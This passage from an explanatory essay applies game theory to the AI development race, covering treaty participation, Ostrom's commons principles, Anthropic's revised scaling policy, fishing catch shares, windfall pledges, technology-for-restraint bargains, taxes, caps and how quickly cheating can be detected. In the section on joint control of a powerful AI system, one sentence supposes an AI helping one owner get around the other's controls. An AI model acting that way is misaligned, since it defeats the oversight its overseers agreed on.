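| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A member of the full treaty gains 50 billion, but would gain 81.5 billion if it left and the other nine carried on. A member of a four-country treaty gains 14 billion and would gain 15.5 billion outside. Leaving brings no advantage only when membership has shrunk to three, since a member then gets 11.5 billion either way. Barrett concluded that, in general, a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries do on their own.

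But the treaty of three still raises total cuts from 10 units to 16, and every country gains, including the seven that stay out. In other versions of the model, outsiders pollute more when members pollute less, as the second fisher did, but some of the benefit usually remains. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a member does not emit stays out of the air, no matter who emits the rest.

In a race, the members' restraint may benefit only the outsiders. If three of ten equal competitors in a lottery contest halve their effort and the others do not change theirs, each outsider's chance of winning rises from 10 to about 12 per cent and each member's falls to about 6. Somebody still finishes first. Whether anyone is safer depends on the source of the danger:

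- If each competitor adds its own danger, as in Gan's model, the coalition reduces the total.
- If the danger depends on the least cautious competitor, as in Polborn's, it does not change.
- If it depends only on the winner's conduct, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, a coalition of the most careful competitors can make things worse, because a careless one is then more likely to win.

Who joins also matters more than how many. Faysse describes models of a commons in which the richer users hold back while the poorer ones do not. A large user bears more of the damage it causes, so it has more reason to show restraint. In a race, the leaders' advantage is instead that they can lose some time and still be ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the leading closed AI models are about four months ahead of the best open ones, so if every developer of a leading closed model joined a coalition, they could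 give up about that much time in total.

The lead might last longer than that, because followers learn from leaders. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a country that slows its own laboratories while a rival continues from behind. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, so slowing the leader also slows the follower somewhat. But the follower has its own safety practices, and its research alone can cause a global catastrophe. In the main version of the model, the dangerous period ends for everyone when either country finishes. If the leader slows too much, the less cautious follower finishes first.

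### Treaties that wait for enough members

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Such a clause lets a country sign without risking that it alone will make sacrifices.

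Suppose the treaty in the example takes effect only if all ten countries join. Each then chooses between 50 billion with the treaty and 9.5 billion without it, so each signs. But if one country later leaves, the treaty is supposed to lapse, even though the other nine would get 41.5 billion each by carrying on and only 9.5 billion by letting the treaty lapse. The country that leaves can therefore expect them to carry on. The Montreal Protocol's members also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made leaving costly. Barrett considered this safeguard important to the protocol's success.

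A threat to abandon restraint is more believable in a race than in a commons, because when one laboratory breaks an agreement, the others usually do better by racing too. But as in the repeated games described earlier, the threat works only if the others discover the breach before the laboratory that cheated has won.

An agreement to restrain a race also needs a stricter minimum for participation. Countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals were enough to start protecting the ozone layer, but an agreement covering two-thirds of the world's AI research might leave out the laboratory that wins. The minimum would have to include every competitor close enough to win, and each of them could then block the agreement or demand concessions for joining. A minimum participation clause also doesn't stop members from cheating in secret, because it only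 determines when their obligations begin.

### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared commons that users had governed successfully themselves, some for centuries, with commons where users had tried and failed. She identified eight "design principles", features that the successful cases tended to share. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked the principles against 91 studies and found them well supported. None of this evidence comes from winner-take-all races, so the last column of the table is based on reasoning about how races work.

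| Principle | Example in a commons | In a race |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everybody knows which boats may fish in the bay | Needs a substitute |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Farmers who take more water do more of the repairs | Needs a substitute |
| A say in the rules for those who must follow them | Fishers vote on the length of the season | Carries over |
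| Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them | Farmers check one another's use of the canal | Carries over, but is harder |
| Graduated sanctions | A small fine for a first offence and larger ones later | Needs a substitute |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A weekly meeting hears complaints | Carries over until someone wins |
| Government respect for the users' right to organise | Officials accept the village's rules | Depends on the law |
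| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Canal groups belong to a river association | Carries over, but the top layer is weak |

Monitoring takes little effort in many irrigation systems because the farmer waiting for his turn can see whether the one before him takes too long. Competitors in a race have at least as strong a reason to watch each other, but much of what they would need to see happens inside buildings and computers. Inspectors sent by a rival could also steal its methods. Outside inspectors trusted by all the competitors could do the inspections with less risk.

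Letting participants help write the rules is useful for much the same reason in both settings. Laboratories know which measurements are meaningful and may be more willing to keep to limits they helped write. But the fishers who write the rules for a bay also suffer most of the harm if the stock collapses, whereas a disaster from a dangerous technology would fall mostly on people outside the laboratories. Those people would need a say too.

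It is harder to identify everyone in a race than everyone who shares a fishery. A village can list its boats, but a new competitor may work in secret, and a large prize attracts newcomers. An agreement could instead cover anyone who uses more than a certain amount of a scarce and visible input, such as specialised computer chips. Matching what each party gives up to what it gains is harder still, because the loser of a winner-take-all race gains nothing in return for its restraint. An equal slowdown for everyone also preserves the leader's lead, so those behind have reason to call it unfair.

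Graduated sanctions work in a commons because a single offence does little damage and the offender will be back next season, so a small fine reminds him of the rules without driving him out. In a race, one offence may decide the outcome, so a penalty would have to take effect before the finish. For example, each competitor could pay a deposit at the start and lose it for breaking the rules.

Once someone has won outright, fines, hearings and votes lose their force because the winner no longer needs the others' cooperation. No court could take back a decisive military advantage, for example. The exception is a prize that depends on an outside authority, such as a patent, which a court can cancel.

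Governments can also obstruct cooperation among users. Competition law restricts agreements between rival firms, and firms that promise each other to develop products more slowly may look like a cartel. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. When countries make an agreement, no higher authority can permit or forbid it, but none can support the national and company rules beneath it either.

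### "If everyone else does"

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Fudenberg and Koh quote him as answering, "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as agreeing, "I would prefer that." Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

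Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race a stag hunt. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and could give the same answers, so an answer given on stage cannot show whether the firm would keep to the pause.

A binding conditional pledge would work in either game. Suppose each laboratory signs a contract to stop on a given date if all its rivals have signed too. No laboratory can then end up stopping alone or racing on after the others have stopped. The contract needs a date because two laboratories that each promise to stop after the other has stopped will wait forever. It also has to define who counts as a rival and what counts as stopping, and somebody has to enforce it.

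Without enforcement, a conditional pledge mainly signals what a company intends. That can help in a stag hunt, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that makes the pledge gains by breaking it. Likewise, in Gan's model, even if all three laboratories promised to adopt the coordinated pace, each would still do better by speeding up.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge

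In September 2023, Anthropic published a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. A new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains that promise.

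Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The company argues in its policy that the total risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

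Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement accompanying the policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards that future models might need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, could be impossible for one company to achieve.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that meeting the old policy's next security standards in time would probably require a pause, perhaps for years. He doubted that other developers would pause too, and thought that outsiders would mostly see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained unclear. He did not rule out that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to warn of the danger, but he opposed promising one in advance.

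The old policy had done some good. Anthropic says it put stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in place in May 2025, at a reasonable cost and without waiting for anyone. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. This fits the comparison of the three games, in which a party can hold back alone when it loses little ground by doing so. The company gave up the part of the policy that might have made it lose its place in the race.

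Critics object both to the change and to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Others argued that if competition forces a company to drop its safeguards, it should say loudly that the world needs a pause, and that the company's leaders have a financial interest in carrying on. Karnofsky replied that he had never expected voluntary pauses to be the main benefit of such policies and had always seen the policies as a step towards regulation.

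Williams and Freund take a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a real pause, because it is costly, would have been a more believable warning than a published report. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

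They also point out that the old policy was already conditional. From its second version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. The company used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if others were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. This difference matters most when companies don't know what their competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often.

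An appendix to the policy sets out two conditions under which the company would delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of a top research team:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
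- **All its competitors are careful.** If every developer with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Under the first promise, Anthropic holds back only as far as its lead allows. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second, which makes it like a treaty that requires every country to join. The appendix also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar cost, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic's July 2026 version still lists the appendix.

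Neither of the promises to delay applies in a close race with one careless rival. Yet in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors take the greatest risks when they know they are nearly level.

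## Sharing or dividing the prize

Anthropic's promises to delay require a company to risk losing the prize but don't change what the prize is worth. Competitors or governments could instead change how much the winner gets and how much the others keep. Fishery managers have done this on a large scale, because in many fisheries people were racing each other to catch fish from a shared stock.

### How fishing fleets stopped racing

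A government can protect a fish stock by capping the fleet's total catch for the year and closing the season once the boats reach the cap. But the cap also makes the boats compete for a fixed prize. Suppose the permitted catch sells for 10 million dollars, and ten equal boats could land it for 3 million if they didn't race. If each boat's share of the catch equals its share of the spending, the formula for a lottery contest implies that together they will spend 9 million, on bigger engines and other ways to fish faster. As Smith, Birkenbach and Kaczan (2017) explain in *Slowing the race to fish*, limiting the total catch leaves fish for the future but does not remove the incentive to race, and can even strengthen it.

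Alaska's halibut fishery was an extreme case. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the growing number of boats shortened the season even when the catch limit stayed the same or rose. In many areas, the season eventually shrank to 24-hour periods.

In 1995 regulators introduced *catch shares*, which give each holder a fixed fraction of the year's total catch, so a boat no longer gets more fish by hurrying. In the ten-boat example, each boat could land its tenth without rushing, and the fleet would spend 3 million dollars instead of 9 million. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that the fleet could now fish from March until November instead of in two or three 24-hour openings.

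One fishery might have changed for other reasons, so the economists Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith looked for the same effect across the United States in a 2017 *Nature* study. Birkenbach summarises it in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*. The researchers paired each of 39 fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not adopt them at the same time, and compared how the timing of their catches changed. On average, fishers with catch shares took about one month longer to land 80 per cent of the year's catch.

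The season became shorter in a handful of fisheries, against the average trend. Most of these were for cheaper species that fishers catch alongside more valuable ones. Birkenbach suggests that fishers caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the others. The study included only fisheries with monthly records, which excluded several large Alaskan ones, including pollock.

A slower season should also raise prices, because fresh fish sells for more than frozen fish and the catch no longer arrives all at once. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues tested this on the same 39 fisheries in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* and found mixed results. Some fishers apparently used their new freedom to cut costs instead. The evidence that dividing the catch slows the race is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises prices.

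### What made the catch divisible

A tenth of the halibut catch is worth roughly a tenth of the whole, so regulators could divide the catch without destroying its value. They already set a limit on the total catch, and they could bar boats without a share from fishing. Inspectors could weigh the fish at the dock. A quota holder who cheated also risked losing quota for future seasons.

Applicants received shares in proportion to their landings in their best five years between 1984 and 1990, according to Alaska's Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission. Even with past catches as a basis for the division, the programme came after fourteen years of deliberation, as NOAA Fisheries' *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program for Sablefish and Halibut* (1997) recounts. About 5,500 people received halibut shares, and newcomers had to buy theirs.

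Laboratories racing towards an invention have no equivalent of past catches on which to base shares, and a tenth of an unfinished invention may be worth nothing. Technology agreements therefore have to divide something else, such as money, knowledge or control.

### How much the winner would have to share

In the earlier example, skipping the safety test raised a firm's chance of winning a 100-million-dollar patent by 10 percentage points and added 3 million dollars to its expected accident losses. A firm would keep the test if the winner ended up with less than 30 million more than the loser, because the better chance of winning would then be worth less than 3 million. Both firms would therefore do the test if the winner had to pay the loser more than 35 million, since the winner would keep less than 65 million and the loser would receive more than 35 million.

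Splitting the prize equally would remove the premium for winning, but it could also remove the incentive to do useful research. In Doraszelski's example of free imitation, firms that could all enjoy the prize did too little work.

A 1982 result by Dale Mortensen gives a more precise rule for how much the winner should pay. As reported in Johnston (2005), *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use*, a race no longer causes excessive effort if the winner compensates each loser for the value of its place in the race. If that place was worth 20 million dollars just before a rival made the discovery, the rival pays 20 million. Each firm then takes into account the loss its success would cause the others.

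The value of a place in the race depends on a firm's costs, which outsiders cannot see and losers have reason to understate. Johnston describes a possible solution to this problem, in which firms bid for a fixed number of places and those that get in pay the highest losing bid. The organiser would have to repeat the auction at each stage of the race, which requires an authority that can exclude losing firms.

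### Joint laboratories and pooled patents

In a research joint venture, firms that might have raced pay for one project and share its results. In the earlier version of Loury's race, two partners would keep a surplus of 64 million dollars, compared with 43 million for two rivals. But the partners would take longer to make the discovery, so patients waiting for a drug might prefer the race.

Firms can also use a joint venture to stop competing on price. American guidance therefore calls for judging qualifying joint ventures case by case on their effects, as Gan notes, rather than treating them all as illegal. Firms can reduce the problem by sharing only early research. Sematech, which American chipmakers founded in 1987, worked on manufacturing methods that all its members needed, while the members continued to compete with their own chips.

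Partners still have reasons to cheat. A member with a promising idea may keep it for a private project and use the venture to learn what the others know. A firm that believes it is far ahead will want more than an equal share and may refuse to join. Outsiders can continue the race, as in any partial agreement.

In a patent pool, firms license their patents to one another and usually to outsiders, and divide the royalties. American sewing-machine makers formed one in 1856, when each held patents that the others needed to make a good machine. In a pool, a firm that loses the race for one patent can still earn money from its other patents and use the winner's invention.

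A patent pool works because each member can block the others. A firm whose single patent covers the whole product needs nothing from its rivals, so it has little reason to share the patent with them. A pool also depends on courts that enforce patents and contracts. The pool settles disputes over existing inventions, but firms may still race to obtain the next patent to claim a larger share of the royalties.

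### Promises to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output, or more than a trillion dollars. This pledge is easier for a company to accept than an immediate tax because it costs almost nothing now and would probably never take effect.

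If both firms racing for the $100 million patent were bound by a pledge to give away half its value, winning would be worth $50 million to either. In a lottery contest, their total spending would fall from $50 million to $25 million. But skipping the safety test would still gain a firm $5 million in expected winnings and cost it $3 million. For both firms to do the test, they would have to pledge more than $70 million of the prize.

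Paying the loser 35 million has the same effect on the premium, because each dollar makes winning less attractive and losing more attractive, whereas a donation to the public only makes winning less attractive. But the donation may be fairer, since people outside the race bear much of the danger.

A firm that makes the pledge alone lowers its own chance of winning. If winning is worth 50 million to it and 100 million to its rival, it spends less and wins only one time in three. The pledge also covers only money, so a government that wants military superiority, or a founder who wants to decide how people use the technology, would keep most of the incentive to win.

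Companies can also withdraw a promise before anyone has won. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, leaving the non-profit with about a quarter of the company. The non-profit would still receive part of any windfall, but investors' returns are no longer limited.

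### A promise to help the leader

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously if that project comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Such a promise could matter most in a close finish. Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which two teams are 0.3 apart in capability, and the leader takes so few precautions that disaster follows 70 per cent of the time. If the laggard stopped competing, the leader could take full precautions and still finish first. The laggard's staff and computers could then help with the safety work.

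The clause does less to restrain the race before it is triggered. The first laboratory to get close to AGI would gain its rival's help as well as its withdrawal, so competitors may race harder to get there. If there are several rivals, the leader remains under pressure unless every close one stops.

The laggard has to decide for itself whether the leader shares its values and is close enough to success. It has a reason to decide against the leader, because helping means giving up the prize just when it seems within reach. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so the laggard does not know in advance what it would get in return for helping. If it stops competing before agreeing on terms, the leader has little reason to offer good ones.

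### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain that compensates the laggard during the race. Two states compete to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings a lasting benefit to the first state to reach it and a lasting loss to the other. Along the way, research produces ordinary discoveries that are immediately useful, but it also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

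Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts research or the leader stops sharing, both race from then on.

The leader becomes certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Whether they keep the bargain depends on the gap:

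- If the gap is small, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking the leader and prefers to race.
- If the gap is large, the leader will almost certainly win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries.

In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, the bargain holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard would break it if the gap were one, and the leader would break it if the gap were three or more.

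In that case, ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would continue its research without a deal. If they are worth less, a laggard far enough behind may give up by itself, or the leader may share technology simply to prevent accidents. If they are worth too much, the bargain is impossible however large the gap between leader and laggard.

A more important breakthrough can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm to the loser in their example from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard accepts the bargain whatever the gap between them, but the leader always refuses because it has too little to lose from a race to justify giving up its discoveries.

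The leader could also offer the laggard money. After a single large payment, however, the laggard can resume its research. If the leader pays regularly instead, it keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, and it can stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to race. A laggard that expects this will start racing while it still has a chance, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. Money still works in some of the cases Stafford and Trager examine, including some where sharing technology does not.

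The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research without the leader seeing it, but the deal sometimes still holds because the research costs money and may cause an accident that reveals it. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on fixed dates. This arrangement can fail through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing new may have nothing left to share.

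Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts covered only the spread of weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected that they would get nothing in return. The negotiators then added guarantees of help with peaceful nuclear energy.

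The evidence that this technical assistance prevented the spread of nuclear weapons is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite research that links such assistance to a higher chance of seeking nuclear weapons, although one of those studies links joining the treaty to a lower chance. Security guarantees from the superpowers also gave some countries a reason not to build a bomb. The nuclear-armed states had already won that race when they signed, so the treaty does not show that rivals would make such a bargain while either could still win.

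The model also leaves the final prize undivided. The laggard accepts its eventual loss because it expects many useful discoveries before then. As the breakthrough gets closer, the laggard has less to gain from waiting, and after the breakthrough its threat to race gives it no leverage.

### Publishing everything at once

Gan considers a more complete form of sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. The laboratories then all work from the same knowledge and reach the goal at the same time. This ends the race, because a laboratory cannot improve its chance of winning the commercial prize by speeding up.

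Publication also removes the hazard externality in Gan's model. With three laboratories, extra research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same increase by all three, so it brings a third of the benefit of earlier arrival and a third of the added danger. Each laboratory therefore weighs benefit against danger in the same proportion as someone setting a common rule would, and chooses the same slow pace.

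Gan points out several ways in which actual publication would fall short:

- **Release lags.** A laboratory that waits before publishing has a head start in the meantime. With his numbers, a lasting lead of six months would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.6.
- **Private research.** A laboratory that keeps one important finding to itself can use everything its rivals publish and still get ahead. Each has a reason to do this, and outsiders may not notice that anything is missing.
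- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach laboratories in other countries, which need not publish their own. Limiting access to domestic laboratories would require a way to keep the findings from leaking.

A further objection is that the model leaves out misuse. A finding that helps a careful laboratory build a better system may also help a criminal group or a hostile government. If the laboratories publish a system's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Publication could therefore reduce the danger from racing but increase the number of people able to cause harm. It could also attract new competitors, whereas Gan's result assumes a fixed number.

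Publishing only safety research would avoid much of this risk. But it would leave the contest in place, because laboratories could still get ahead with secret capability research.

### Why rivals do not simply split the prize

In a lottery contest, each of the two drug firms expects a profit of 25 million dollars. Both would do better to divide the 100-million-dollar patent in any way that gives each more than 25 million. The political scientist James Fearon raised the same puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two countries can divide 100 dollars peacefully or pay 20 dollars each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 30 dollars to each. Both would do better with a split of 50 dollars each, or even 69 and 31.

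Agreements to divide the prize can fail because the parties disagree about their chances of winning, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its own. If two laboratories both claim an 80 per cent chance of winning, no division can give each of them 80 per cent of the prize. Either could try to prove its claim by revealing its work, but that would help its rival catch up.

The prize may also be hard to divide. Two countries cannot each have military superiority over the other. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes often explain war, because a winner can pay the loser in money or make concessions on another issue. The parties can also take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided damaging fights by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

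A lottery could in principle settle a technology race too. The drug firms could agree to toss a coin and have the loser abandon its research. Each would then expect nearly 50 million dollars instead of 25 million. But the loser would gain by secretly continuing, unless a court or its rival could stop it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the parties cannot divide a prize, some agreement is better for both than fighting. In his view, they fail to reach one because they cannot bind themselves to keep it, not because the prize is indivisible.

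### Promises after the finish

A winner-take-all technology makes this problem worse by changing the balance of power. Suppose two countries are bargaining over benefits worth 100 billion dollars a year for ten years. If they fight now, each can expect 30 billion a year after costs, or 300 billion over the decade. They agree to share equally, but after one year the leader will perfect a weapon. From then on, the laggard could get only 5 billion a year by fighting.

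The leader will then have no reason to pay much more than 5 billion a year, whatever it has promised. The laggard can therefore expect 50 billion in the first year and 45 billion over the other nine, a total of 95 billion, which is far less than the 300 billion it can expect from fighting at once. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when both sides have complete information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack.

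**Paying before the finish.** The leader could pay while the laggard can still punish it for breaking the agreement. In the example, it would have to pay 255 billion dollars in the first year, since the laggard can expect only 45 billion afterwards. But only 100 billion is available that year. The leader could try to borrow the rest against its future winnings, but lenders would also doubt that a country with such a weapon would repay them.

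Advance payment works better when power shifts slowly. Suppose the annual amount the laggard could get by fighting falls by only 2 billion dollars each year. If it waits a year, it can fight for 28 billion a year over nine years, or 252 billion. A payment of 48 billion this year is enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the leader can afford it. Slowing the technology could therefore make sharing the prize easier.

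**Joint ownership.** Suppose each drug firm's owners hold 35 per cent of the other firm before the race begins. If the first firm wins the patent, its owners get 65 million dollars, and if the second wins, they get 35 million. The premium for winning falls to 30 million, at which point skipping the safety test is no longer profitable. Nobody has to trust the winner to make a payment later.

Some AI companies already have a stake in a competitor. Google, for example, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. But a one-way stake reduces only the investor's loss if the other company wins. Mutual stakes could encourage rivals to raise prices together, so competition authorities might object. Managers who want personal control or prestige may also race even if their shareholders would rather they didn't.

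Shares also protect their owners only if the law is enforced. A company cannot easily ignore its registered owners, but a government can seize shares held by foreigners, and it need not fear retaliation if it has a decisive military advantage.

Two countries could instead share physical control of a powerful AI system by running it only in a data centre that needs both countries' consent to operate. If the winner stopped sharing the benefits, the loser could switch the system off. In the numerical example, if this arrangement kept the laggard's fallback at 30 billion dollars a year, the laggard would not suddenly lose its bargaining power, and the promise to pay 50 billion would become believable.

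Joint control of an AI system works only if neither country can run the system elsewhere. A stolen copy of its weights and enough computers would defeat the arrangement, and so might an AI that helped one owner get around the other's controls. Either country could also threaten a shutdown to demand a larger share. The countries would have to set up the controls while the result of the race was still uncertain, because a leader close to winning gains less from giving its rival a veto.

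The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all the dangerous stages of production. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto over punishing violations, and the negotiations failed.

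## Binding limits on speed, and how they could be checked

Sharing the prize slows a race by making victory worth less, whereas a binding limit makes speed itself expensive or illegal. The two standard ways to do this in a commons are to tax each unit of effort and to cap each user's effort.

### Taxes and caps

In the simple commons described earlier, two users make a total effort of 0.67, although 0.50 would be best for them jointly. At that level, each extra unit of effort by one user reduces the other's payoff by 0.25. If a government charges 0.25 per unit, the users cut their total effort to 0.50. A cap of 0.25 on each user gives the same result. The tax works because it equals the harm to the other user, which is the only effect each user was ignoring.

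A competitor in a dangerous race ignores both the danger it creates for others and the chance of winning it takes from its rivals. A tax equal to the shared harm accounts only for the danger. In the earlier example, two firms could each save a month by skipping a safety test. A firm that skipped it alone gained 10 million dollars in expected winnings and added a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing each firm 300 million. If the accident would cost the public 200 million, rather than the 3 billion assumed before, skipping the test causes 8 million dollars of expected damage, with 3 million falling on the firm itself and 5 million on everyone else.

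If a regulator charges $5 million for skipping the test, a firm will still skip it, because the total cost is $8 million and the gain is $10 million. Its rival does the same, so each again has an even chance of winning. Together they have caused about $16 million of expected damage to finish a month earlier. The charge would have to exceed $7 million to stop them. To set it, the regulator would need to know how much the firms expect to gain by getting ahead, as well as how much damage an accident would do.

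Gan does not model a tax, but one sized to the shared harm would presumably make each of his three laboratories count all the danger it creates, a case he does model. In that case, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a common rule. A tax would do better when the technology is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk, Gan's figures imply that the same change would lower it to about 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule.

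A tax on all research spending is also a blunt way to slow a contest. In the lottery contest for the 100-million-dollar patent, two firms spend a total of 50 million, including any tax, however expensive research is. A 100 per cent tax therefore halves their research to 25 million and sends the other 25 million to the government. Cutting research to 5 million would require a 900 per cent tax. A cap of 2.5 million per firm would achieve the same cut, and the firms would prefer it because each would have an expected profit of 47.5 million instead of 25 million.

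A cap has to bind each competitor separately, because a cap on the industry's total would start a scramble for shares, as it did among the halibut boats. If firms could trade their shares of the cap, the one that most wanted to win might buy them all. A cap also covers only what regulators can define. If they limit computer chips, laboratories can still compete by hiring researchers and finding better algorithms.

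Making chips more expensive can reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A higher price makes them buy less for both purposes. The net effect on safety depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, a higher price makes two identical developers safer only when a 1 per cent rise in performance reduces safety by more than 1 per cent.

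When θ is 2, doubling all the computing power lowers a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 29%, so a tax that shrinks both budgets helps. When θ is 0.5, doubling raises those odds by 19%, and the tax does harm. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does, so nobody can yet say whether the tax would help or do harm in the case of AI.

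### Safety rules that leave speed free

If a government required every laboratory to spend more on safety but let each choose its own pace, the laboratories in Gan's model would trade part of the added safety for speed. As the danger falls, another month of delay prevents less harm, so fewer delays seem worth losing ground to rivals.

| Computing power that every laboratory must spend on safety | Share that racing laboratories spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe when they race | Chance under a common rule on research |
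|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The safety rule reduces the danger by 21 percentage points in the last row, but a common rule reduces it far more, even when safety spending stays at 5 per cent. In the last row the laboratories leave no computing power for their customers, which is possible only because Gan excludes customer revenue from their payoffs. Real companies need that revenue and would probably speed up less.

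Even a rule that limits speed can backfire if it binds only one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds to its model a foreign rival that starts six months behind and never slows down. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe in the model is 80 per cent. If the leading country held its laboratories to the pace that would be best without a foreign rival, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. If the leader instead devotes a constant share of its computing power to research, the best share that keeps it ahead is 2.5 per cent, which lowers the risk to 57 per cent. A rule that allows 5 per cent for research but requires 25 per cent for safety lowers the risk further, to 41 per cent.

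Two other domestic rules increase the global risk. One slows development whenever the monthly danger reaches a ceiling, and raises the risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The other requires researchers to use AI models that are some months old, and raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules would make the leading country's own laboratories safer if it had no rival. But they cause most of their delay late in development, when the systems are most dangerous, and the unrestrained follower then catches up.

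### Catching a cheat in time

A limit that binds rivals can hold only if they can discover and answer cheating before it wins. The timing condition is

detection lag + response time < time the cheat needs to gain a decisive lead

Suppose two countries pause their AI development, with one six months behind the other. Inspectors would need six months to discover a secret programme, and the leader would need two more to restart its own, so responding to cheating would take eight months. In the main example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, partly because it can still learn from what the leader has already done. That leaves four months to spare, but the margin disappears as the pause goes on.

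| When the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up | Months needed to detect and respond | Is the response in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.0 | 8 | Yes |
| After 12 months | 8.6 | 8 | Barely |
| After 18 months | 7.1 | 8 | No |
| After 24 months | 5.7 | 8 | No |

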